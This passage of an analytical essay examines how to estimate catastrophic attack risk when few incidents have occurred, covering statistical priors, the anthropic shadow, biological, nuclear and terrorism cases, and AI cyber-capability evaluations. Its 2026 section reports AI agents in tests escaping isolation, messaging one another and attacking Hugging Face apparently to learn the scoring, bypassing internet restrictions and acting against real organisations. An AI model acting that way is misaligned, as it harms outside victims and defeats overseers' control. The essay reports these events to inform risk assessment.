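All these results depend on the starting odds, which statisticians call the *prior*. Using a prior that assumes very little doesn't avoid the choice, because there is more than one and they give different results. After twenty years without an incident, and assuming a constant rate, a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives an average rate of 0.05 incidents a year, while the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives 0.025. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends forming the prior from whatever is already known about the event. It also concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative", warning that a cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

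A government choosing where to spend money could easily run into this problem. If it gave the same figure of 0.15 to every threat that had produced no incidents in twenty years, it would have no basis for prioritizing between an attack that needs six hard steps and one that needs two.

### Ability, intent and visibility

A period without incidents can mean that technical barriers remain, that few people want to carry out an attack, or that people try and nobody else finds out. These explanations can all be partly true, and they lead to different forecasts.

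In the three-group example, about 1,000 people try each year. When the chain has six steps, about 950 of them fail at the first. If they fail in private, a society could have hundreds of would-be attackers a year and no recorded incidents.

How many attempts outsiders see depends on how far an attempt must get before it becomes visible. They would see 2.6 attempts a year if they noticed everyone who had passed two steps, but one every 48 years if they noticed only those who had passed four. The number of people who pass the first two steps is the same whether the whole chain has six steps or four. Counting them would be good evidence of how many people are trying, but it wouldn't show how close they are to succeeding.

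Righetti's estimates suggest that real attempts could also go mostly unnoticed. He estimates how many people in each group would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus for an attack: 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 per million other science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 per million of everyone else he counts. If those rates also hold for people who lack the ability, two or three people in the world make such an attempt each year. Among people who could succeed, his figures imply roughly one attempt a century.

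He also expects most of them to give up fairly soon. Of those who spend a month on an attempt, he estimates that about 16 per cent would continue for six months and 8 per cent for a year. He based these estimates on bomb plots, other cases, and surveys of experts and forecasters, and checked the pattern against everyday examples of persistence such as gym membership.

Terrorists' recorded attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeed surprisingly often for something so difficult, which is one sign that the records miss failures. In a database Righetti cites, 263 of 581 attempts (45 per cent) succeeded. He notes that such databases probably overrepresent successes because successes are easier to observe.

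Even a physical laboratory can escape notice. Righetti mentions an illegal one in Reedley, California, which officials found because of a breach of building regulations. They hadn't known it was a biological laboratory. In the Swiss project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and another had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk. Neither event would necessarily have appeared in a public list of incidents.

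The authorities may also stop some attempts without disclosing it. Officials with access to secret files may then know of many more attempts than the public does, and the public could wrongly conclude that the work of stopping them is unnecessary. Transformer reports that national security agencies restrict some important information about biological risks, and that Anthropic has said this limits its understanding of who might attack.

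### Are willing attackers rare?

Some experts think biological attacks are rare mainly because hardly anyone wants to carry one out. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism of any kind. His answer was that most people don't want to commit it. Steph Batalis of CSET pointed out that having the skills to use a biological weapon doesn't necessarily make someone want to. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

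The rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the rate of attempts among those graduates. If 10,000 people join the pool every year for 25 years and nobody leaves, they accumulate about three million person-years. If none of them made a serious attempt in that time, the rate is probably below one per million people a year. Righetti estimates the rate for such people at 0.3 per million. At that rate, we would expect about one attempt from the whole pool, with a 40 per cent chance of none. The record is strong evidence that very few biologists become attackers, but it isn't enough to distinguish his estimate from zero, and the evidence would be weaker still if some attempts went unseen.

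A shortage of willing attackers limits how bad things could get, which is the best reason to hope that it explains the lack of incidents. In the three-group example, one actor in 1,000 tries each year and six steps remain, which gives 0.006 successes a year. The rate would be the same if only one actor in 430,000 tried each year but two steps remained, so we couldn't tell the two cases apart by counting successes. But if every step disappeared, there would be about 1,000 successes a year in the first case and only two or three in the second.

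Rare intent keeps the eventual number of successful attacks low, but removing the next step could still have a large effect. Removing one step multiplies the rate of successful attacks by 19 when there are few willing attackers and two steps left, compared with 1.4 when there are many willing attackers and six steps left. Even two or three successes a year would be a catastrophe when a single one could kill millions of people.

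People also disagree about whether those who newly gain the ability to attack would be as reluctant to use it as today's biologists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that powerful AI will make malicious people of otherwise average intelligence more capable, and thinks there may be many of them. On this view, the good behaviour of people with doctorates is weak evidence of how others would behave, because long training and a career may select for people with little wish to do harm.

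By contrast, Righetti estimates that people with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. This is why, in his estimate, good AI coaching raises the number of capable people elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold. If the newly capable people were as willing as those who are already capable, the risk would also rise elevenfold. His rates are judgements, and he says that experts strongly debate how rare the motive is.

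Intent may also depend on ability, because people rarely plan seriously for something they believe they can't do. An attack that looks impossible will therefore attract few attempts, even from people who want the result. Righetti reports that terrorists who act alone usually choose simple plots, and that many observers attribute the absence of successful attacks with infectious organisms to the difficulty of carrying them out. If difficulty is the reason, more people would show an intent to carry out such attacks if they became easier.

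He builds a modest version of this into his estimates by assuming that when AI coaching makes the work easier, the share of people without doctorates who would try doubles. A rough calculation from his central figures suggests that without this doubling, the risk would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold. If attempts also doubled in the three-group example, the sixteenfold rise from three steps to two would become more than thirtyfold.

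However, motive depends only partly on ability. Many terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs or assassinations serve that purpose better than biological weapons. An infectious disease could also kill the attacker's own supporters. These reasons would remain even if such weapons became easier to make, though they apply less to a loner with no supporters or to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

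Ord argues instead that the pool of people who could cause a worldwide catastrophe may grow thousands or millions of times larger, so that it would eventually include someone with even an extremely rare motive to do so. If one person in ten million has such a motive, a pool of 100,000 capable people has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such person. A pool a thousand times larger would include ten on average.

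Thorstad objects that Ord hasn't shown that the technology will give those people the means. He also disputes Ord's main example of a group that wanted to destroy humanity, and thinks Ord needs much stronger evidence for a claim as extraordinary as a one in thirty chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. This is a fair demand, since showing that a few people in a large pool would have the motive proves little if nobody in the pool can carry out every step of an attack.

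Thorstad's essay cites critics of alarm about amateur biology, who say there is little empirical support for it. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that even if amateur biology were certain to be very dangerous in 2085, we wouldn't yet have seen the incidents that proved it. Thorstad can reasonably ask for evidence about the technology and the people, but the absence of past disasters can't settle a disagreement about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

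Researchers also have too few cases to separate the explanations statistically. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, and contrasts this with the huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks. With thousands of cases, researchers could check whether attacks became more common when the knowledge spread, but they can't tell from a couple of dozen whether knowledge was ever the barrier.

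### The anthropic shadow

Some events would leave nobody to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that such events look rarer in the historical record than they are, because people can only look back on a past that their ancestors survived. They call the histories that nobody could observe the *anthropic shadow*.

Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption that has an even chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets like ours, about 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on about 50 of them. That leaves about 550 planets with people, of which only 50, or about 9 per cent, would have had an eruption. The true chance, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

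The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive such an event, anyone looking back would find none in their past, however common such events were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates of such a risk based only on history. They recommend looking for evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's survival, such as surveys of nearby stars.

Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that this conclusion is wrong. He accepts that if the chance of an eruption is 50 per cent, survivors will tend to find eruptions in only about 9 per cent of past periods. But that doesn't mean survivors who find eruptions in 9 per cent of periods should believe the chance is 50 per cent. If the chance were that high, an eruption would probably have killed them long ago, so their survival is evidence that it is lower.

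A longer history shows how the two effects combine. Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which they survived. The chance of an eruption in each period might have been one in two or one in eleven.

- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven.
- Among histories that people survive, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two.

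The combined evidence favours one in eleven by about 72 to 1. We would get exactly the same factor if we treated the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses and ignored the danger to observers. Thomas thinks people who worry about the anthropic shadow have noticed the factor of four but not the factor of 280.

Thomas argues that people's survival for long enough to study eruptions is evidence that deadly ones are rare. The idea of an anthropic shadow is tempting partly because it resembles a familiar point about sampling. Someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes will catch only large fish, and learns nothing from this about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that what we can learn depends on why the net has those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes would be evidence that there are no small fish.

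Thomas also imagines a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. She studies Earth's history, finds few eruptions and no fatal ones, and reasonably concludes that eruptions are rare. He sees no reason why a person on Earth studying the same history should reach a different conclusion merely because that person would not have existed if there had been a fatal eruption.

His argument depends partly on how people should reason about their own existence, and he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejected the correction but described its position as extremely uncertain. Thomas's case seems stronger because it uses all the evidence that survivors have, including their own survival.

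The dispute hardly matters for most of the attacks discussed so far. In the 2010 model, if a rare event has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving people to record it, the correction is only about a tenth of one per cent. Righetti's high figure for deaths in an epidemic started by a lone attacker is ten million. More than 99 per cent of the world's population would survive such an epidemic, so we would know if one had happened in the past twenty years.

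The shadow could matter only for an event that left few or no observers, and even then mainly for natural hazards, which have a long history to study. Ćirković and colleagues say it is generally hard to learn about human-made dangers from the distant past, and Thomas notes that we have little evidence about catastrophes that new technologies might cause. A technology that has existed for thirty years has had at most thirty years without incidents. Even if Thomas is right, the rule of three could then rule out only rates above 0.1 events a year, and only if the technology had stayed the same throughout.

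## Whether smaller incidents have come first

People have carried out a few biological attacks, and we can use these, along with cases from other fields, to test the fifth premise, that smaller incidents need not come before large ones. For each case, we can ask whether a smaller event came first, whether people saw and understood it, whether they had time to act, and whether anyone did.

No terrorist has yet caused a catastrophe with a biological weapon, so the biological cases show how people treat small incidents but not whether a large one would follow. Biological attacks also haven't grown steadily larger over time. According to Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Japanese biological attacks in China during the Second World War killed at least tens of thousands of people. Every biological attack described below was smaller and came later.

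### Four biological cases

In September 1984, people began to fall ill after eating at restaurants in The Dalles, a town of about 10,500 people in Oregon. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune nearby, had poisoned the food to try to sway a county election. Török, Tauxe and colleagues (1997), in *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*, counted 751 cases and no deaths. Of the 674 patients with a known date of onset, 88 fell ill in a first wave and 586 in a second.

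The first wave could have served as a warning, but there was very little time to act on it. Health officials began to receive reports on 17 September, and the second wave began two days later. On 25 September, the day after that wave peaked, they closed every salad bar in town. This made sense whether the cause was an accident or an attack, so officials could limit the harm before they knew which it was. They also passed reports of suspicious events to the police. But it took more than a year to establish that this was an attack, and doing so depended on the collapse of the commune and a matching sample from its laboratory. The poisoners were therefore free to try again before the election, which was still six weeks away when the salad bars closed.

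The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried to carry out biological attacks in the early 1990s and failed. It then turned to nerve gas. In June 1994 it released the gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen and injuring many more. Matsumoto was a clear precursor, since the same group had used the same kind of weapon nine months before the subway attack. But the police spent months suspecting a local man whose wife had been badly hurt in Matsumoto. By early 1995 they suspected Aum and were preparing to raid it, but the group attacked the subway before the raid took place.

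The subway attack did serve as a warning elsewhere. In 1996 the US Congress passed a law to train local emergency services for attacks with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Aum's biological failures became widely known only after the subway attack. People still disagree about whether to be reassured that a rich group with trained scientists failed to carry out a biological attack, or worried that such a group wanted to. Both points are true, and a rough calculation shows which should count for more.

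Suppose an analyst thinks a group like this appears either once a century or once a decade, and that its chance of success is either 1 or 10 per cent, with both options equally likely in each case. Exactly one group tries in the next ten years, and it fails. The failure hardly changes the analyst's view of the difficulty, because failure was likely either way. But the attempt makes the once-a-decade rate about four times as likely as the once-a-century rate. The expected rate of successful attacks therefore rises by about 44 per cent, from one in 330 years to one in 230.

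If that failure had stayed secret, the analyst would have counted a decade without attempts and lowered the estimate by about a third.

A single failure is therefore mainly a warning of intent. A run of failures by different groups would be better evidence that success is difficult. Ten independent groups would all fail about 90 per cent of the time if each had a 1 per cent chance of success, but only about 35 per cent of the time if each had a 10 per cent chance. Ten failures by one group would be much weaker evidence, since they probably share a cause.

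In 1979, an anthrax leak from a Soviet military research site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so the leak was evidence of a secret programme. Outsiders learned of the incident fairly quickly, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts doubted this, while some Western scientists found it plausible. The false explanation kept them arguing until 1992, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility. The programme had continued in the meantime.

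The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The first known letters went out on 18 September, but doctors didn't identify the first case until early October. A second batch followed on 9 October. As in Oregon, the first wave gave almost no useful warning of the second, because people recognised it too late.

The letters prompted a large response to the wider danger. Danzig notes that the United States and other countries tightened controls on access to dangerous organisms, but the controls varied and many samples were already in circulation. The American government also spent much more on biodefence. Williams and colleagues report that the likely sender worked at a biodefence laboratory, so this spending may have increased the number of people with the kind of access he had. By 2009, according to Danzig, the United States had almost 1,400 high-containment laboratories.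 The response may have made the country better at coping with an attack but done less about the probable source of this one, a biodefence laboratory.

### A catastrophe that starts small

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, asks in *If a Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Materializes* (Lipsitch, 2017) at what stage people would recognise a global biological catastrophe. He thinks some would be obvious, such as a sharp rise in deaths from a respiratory infection across whole cities. But such events "do not come with warning labels". The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University quotes him as saying that if a single biological event kills 100 million people in the next 50 years, there is a good chance that nobody will recognise its scale from the start.

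This is plausible because epidemics can grow exponentially. An outbreak that doubles every week takes about twenty weeks to grow from 100 cases to 100 million. Halfway through, it has infected about 100,000 people, a thousandth of the eventual total, and might look like a bad but manageable incident. The smaller incident would then be an early stage of the catastrophe, so any warning would come weeks ahead rather than years.

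People can also read too much into early incidents. When a new strain of influenza appeared in 2009, early reports from Mexico led health authorities to fear an enormous death toll. The virus infected a large share of the world's population but was much less deadly than expected. Officials who treat every worrying outbreak as the start of a catastrophe will usually be wrong, and the public may take the next alarm less seriously.

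Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, argue that we should view COVID-19 as a warning shot, since the next biological disaster could be substantially worse. The pandemic was a highly visible warning about the world's poor defences, but a much weaker one about deliberate attacks. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which most experts thought the virus probably had a natural origin, while about a fifth put the chance of some other origin above 50 per cent. Even if the virus came from a laboratory accident, that wouldn't show that a terrorist could complete every step of an attack.

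### From fission to Hiroshima

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a new technology being used catastrophically without a smaller attack first. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in Berlin that uranium atoms could split. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. Less than seven years later, in August 1945, the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb.

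Physicists had plenty of warning. In 1939 several teams showed that a chain reaction might be possible, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing their results. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was conceivable. In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that such a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium, and in December 1942 a team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. Each of these events was a leading indicator because, before anyone had come to harm, it showed that another step was within reach.

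The public had almost none of this. Newspapers speculated about atomic explosives in 1939 and 1940, but scientists and governments then stopped releasing information, and in 1943 American censors asked editors to avoid the subject. When the army tested the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, people saw the flash from far away, and the army told them an ammunition store had exploded. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

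Physics partly explains why no smaller attack came first. A nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material, called a critical mass, so a group that is halfway to a bomb can't set off a smaller nuclear explosion. Secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from tracking its progress. Physicists did have warning, but it led mainly to a faster bomb programme because they feared that Germany would build one first, which shows that people can understand a warning and still respond in a way that brings the danger sooner.

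Later nuclear programmes have been easier to watch. Danzig points out that governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling a short list of items and activities, including testing. He thinks they can effectively control only a small fraction of the equivalent materials, equipment and tests in biology. If Montague is right that anyone who designs a new organism has to test it in the outside world, biology would have visible tests too. However, outsiders could mistake the results for a natural outbreak, whereas today they would recognise a nuclear explosion.

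### Cyber incidents in 2025 and 2026

The most recent evidence comes from computer attacks, where smaller incidents have come first. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money, and who had directed the operation throughout. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a group the company believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the victims and the authorities.

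Anthropic could see both operations because the attackers used its service. It would probably have missed someone who ran an open model on private computers, so the public record may overrepresent attackers who used monitored tools.

In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little or no human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it while taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

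On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. At least one incident therefore came before the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders heard about it too late to draw any lessons.

The companies responded within weeks. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training. But on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the release of a new model planned for October.

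Governments have done less so far. A US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally binding. Compared with the biological cases, people recognised these incidents quickly and acted on them, but the September incident shows that acting on a warning doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

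An agent that attacks without authorisation is an ambiguous warning of deliberate misuse. It's good evidence of how little skill an attack might require, because a system that can break into a company with nobody guiding it could presumably do so for an unskilled person. But it doesn't show how many people want to attack, or whether they could get access to such a system. The two dangers also need partly different remedies. Better isolation during tests might have stopped the July attack, but it would do nothing about a customer who asks an agent to hack a hospital, so a company could fix the first problem and wrongly believe it had fixed the second.

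The 2025 espionage campaign is much more direct evidence of misuse, since people chose the targets. Neither kind of incident shows much about biological attacks, which still require someone to do the laboratory work.

### The sizes of terrorist attacks

Conventional terrorism has produced enough attacks for researchers to study how often large ones occur. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found that the death tolls of severe attacks roughly follow a power law, which is also the distribution Sandberg and Nelson assumed for actor power. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. It estimated an exponent of 2.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people, which means that the number of attacks killing at least x people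 falls in proportion to 1/x^1.4. Each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll therefore makes attacks about 25 times rarer (10^1.4 ≈ 25).

If attacks come in random order, small ones will nearly always come first because they are far more common. The first attack to kill at least 100 people has about a 4 per cent chance of killing at least 1,000.

Clauset and Woodard used this pattern to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by their count, nearly six times as many as the next deadliest attack in the database. They removed it from the data, fitted curves to thousands of random samples of the remaining attacks, and used the curves to estimate the chance of at least one attack that deadly or deadlier between 1968 and 2007. The estimates ranged from 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the type of curve. They found a similar risk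 when they used only attacks from before 2001.

A statistician could therefore have found a warning in the earlier attacks, although none of them looked like a rehearsal. A large attack also becomes more likely as the number of small ones rises. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4 to 12 per cent chance of another attack on that scale if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 19 to 46 per cent chance if there were 2,000.

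These forecasts assume that the process behind the attacks stays the same and that the size of one attack doesn't affect the next. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent. One of the published replies, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), raises a problem with predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard themselves thought the process was unlikely to stay the same in the long term, partly because technology changes. Falling technical barriers would be a change of this kind.

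Chemical and biological attacks seem to follow a different pattern. They accounted for only 19 of the 10,878 attacks that injured or killed anyone in the data that Clauset and colleagues studied. The estimated exponent was 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2, so a tenfold increase in casualties makes an attack only about three times rarer. Small attacks therefore precede large ones much less reliably, as the table shows. The table counts deaths for all weapons, but deaths and injuries together for chemical and biological attacks.

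| Type of attack | Exponent | How much rarer a tenfold larger attack is | Chance that the first attack with at least 10 victims has at least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons | 2.4 | 25 times | 0.2% |
| Chemical or biological, high exponent | 1.7 | 5 times | 4% |
| Chemical or biological, central estimate | 1.5 | 3.2 times | 10% |
| Chemical or biological, low exponent | 1.3 | 2 times | 25% |

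Even on the central estimate, there is a 90 per cent chance that something smaller comes first. The figures for chemical and biological attacks are extremely uncertain. The Tokyo subway attack accounts for about 96 per cent of the casualties in the 19 cases, and Clauset and colleagues say that the database overstates its toll. The other 18 attacks caused only about 196 casualties in total, so the poisoning of 751 people in Oregon can't be among them. Adding or removing one or two cases could change the estimate considerably.

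A worldwide pattern also doesn't mean that each group moves from smaller attacks to larger ones. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) followed 910 groups through their recorded attacks. Groups attacked more often as they gained experience. The median wait until the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack and 21 days after its 25th. But their attacks did not become deadlier. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, compared with 5.1 for deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than a hundred.

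If severity is unrelated to experience, the first of a group's ten attacks has a one in ten chance of being its deadliest. A government that watches only groups with a record of violence will miss some of the worst attacks, since small and unknown groups are as likely to carry out a very deadly one.

This probably applies less to biological weapons. A biological attack takes more steps than one with a gun or a simple bomb, which favours groups with skill and money, and these may take years to build up. Aum had time to fail repeatedly with biological weapons before it succeeded with sarin. If technology reduces the number of steps, newcomers could become as dangerous with biological weapons as they already are with conventional ones.

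### The bias in the cases

The known cases are a biased sample. Williams and colleagues explain that a laboratory accident with no serious effect may go unnoticed, while responsibility for a very large outbreak is hard to establish and those responsible have strong reasons to hide it. The cases we know about therefore tend to be of intermediate severity, to come from relatively open countries, and to involve diseases that are hard to mistake for a natural infection. The Oregon case was nearly missed because the disease could easily be mistaken for a natural infection.

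Researchers also have to decide which incidents to count. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists weapons incidents only from after the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, and calls its criteria "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". That starting date leaves out the Japanese attacks in China, which were far deadlier than anything since. Williams and colleagues report that other researchers, using different criteria, put the historical rate of bioterrorism at 0.7 to 1 event a year, and add that the typical attack kills nobody. Small biological incidents are therefore fairly common, and hardly anyone treats them as warnings.

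Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. After almost any disaster, investigators can find an earlier event that resembled it, as the sarin attack in Matsumoto resembled the later one in Tokyo. To judge whether people should have heeded the earlier event, we'd also need to know how many similar events weren't followed by a disaster. The historical record can also make warnings look less useful than they are. If people act on a warning and prevent a disaster, there is no disaster to study, so histories of disasters overrepresent the warnings that people ignored.

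### Conditions that favour a warning

Whether a warning comes first depends largely on how far an attempt must get before anyone notices it. Suppose a vault has six doors, and a watchman notices only the thieves who have passed the first four. One in a hundred of those thieves gets through the last two doors, so there is a 99 per cent chance that he sees a thief fail before the first theft. Now suppose that thefts become a hundred times as frequent because two of the doors have rusted away. If they were the first two, the chance of a warning is still 99 per cent, but if they were the last two, it falls to zero, because every thief he notices is already in the vault.

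Two technologies could therefore increase the risk equally but have opposite effects on the chance of a warning. One that makes the early, private steps easier should lead to more visible failures, while one that makes the final steps easier would prevent the failures that outsiders might have seen.

A warning is also less likely if the barriers fall quickly. With all six doors in place, the watchman sees someone pass the fourth about once every ten years. If the last two doors rust away within three years, there is about a 74 per cent chance that he will have seen nobody pass the fourth by then.

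Frequent attempts provide a warning only if most of them fail visibly. If each attempt has a chance c of causing a catastrophe and a chance w of failing in a way that outsiders notice, the chance that a visible failure comes first is w / (w + c). If c is Righetti's one in five, the chance of a warning first is 80 per cent when outsiders notice every failure, but only 29 per cent when they notice one failure in ten. Better detection would therefore increase the chance of a warning even if it stopped nobody.

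Finally, a warning is more likely when the harm can range from small to large. A bomb can injure one person or hundreds. An outbreak of infectious disease, by contrast, dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, but above that level it can keep growing. Medium-sized outcomes are still possible, especially if health workers contain the disease, but they are less likely than with explosives.

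| | Many failures for each catastrophe | Harm in many sizes | Visible failures | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional terrorism | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Nuclear weapons, 1938–45 | No | No | Only to insiders | No |
| Biological attack, not contagious | Probably | Yes | Sometimes | Uncertain |
| Biological attack, contagious | Uncertain | Less so | Sometimes | Uncertain |
| AI-assisted computer attack | Yes | Yes | If companies disclose them | No |

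The fifth premise is therefore weakest for conventional terrorism, where large attacks nearly always follow many smaller ones. It is also fairly weak for computer attacks, although a warning there may leave only months to act. It is strongest for a contagious biological attack by a capable group that works in secret and needs only one release, which is the attack most like the nuclear case. A lone amateur is more likely to fail first, but investigators in Oregon took more than a year to recognise even a successful attack.

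## Measuring the steps instead of waiting for incidents

Incidents may come too late or go unrecognised, so another option is to measure the steps themselves. A *leading indicator* is a measurement that changes before harm occurs, such as the share of people who can complete a given step.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to attempt a whole biological attack, so they test some of the steps and estimate the rest. Computer attacks are easier to study because testers can build their own network and let an AI model attack it from beginning to end.

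### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about twenty computers in four sections. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes.

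In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A count of completed attacks would have been zero for every earlier model, but the average number of steps reached was already rising, from about 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Mythos Preview averaged 22.

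AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from three to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least that large would appear more than a third of the time.

The newest detailed results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best in AISI's own tests, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

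The last column of the table shows how often each model would finish if all 32 steps were equally hard and every attempt ended at the first failure. For example, a model that averages 16 steps would have to pass each step about 95 per cent of the time, so it would finish about 22 per cent of its attempts.

| Model | Average steps | Attempts finished | Expected if steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
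| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

In every row, the models finished less often than they would if every step were equally hard. The samples are small, but a few very hard steps in the middle or later part of the chain would produce this pattern. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a step count can't show whether a stalled model lacks the skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going.

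The average was also a poor guide to timing. It rose from 11 to 16 steps in three months, and at that rate it would have reached all 32 around the end of 2026. But the first complete attack came in April, because attempts vary widely. Mythos Preview's average of 22 combines three complete attacks with seven attempts that averaged fewer than 18 steps. Testers who want early warning should therefore track the best attempt as well as the average.

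A completed attack in a test can be an early warning. The strongest models have been available only through their developers' services, where the developers can monitor them. Open-weight models, which people can run privately, have trailed by four to seven months in AISI's recent tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

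### Defenders and real networks

The simulated network has nobody defending it, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured how much AI defenders change the results on simulated networks. Attacking models succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time on undefended networks. When Opus 4.6 defended a network of 15 computers, the attacker took over none of them. On a second network, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of computers taken over by 45 per cent.

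RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise calls for tests with active defenders. The security-testing company Irregular takes another approach, using real software with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's newer model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except the hardest, where neither solved anything. Most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved. Finishing all 32 steps is therefore good evidence that a model can attack a small, poorly defended company, but weak evidence that it can attack a bank.

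These tests carry some risk of their own. In a separate hacking exercise, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

### All-or-nothing scoring

AI researchers had already encountered the difference between counting completed tasks and counting completed steps. Around 2022, many were struck by "emergent" abilities, where small language models scored almost nothing on a task and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often produced the jump.

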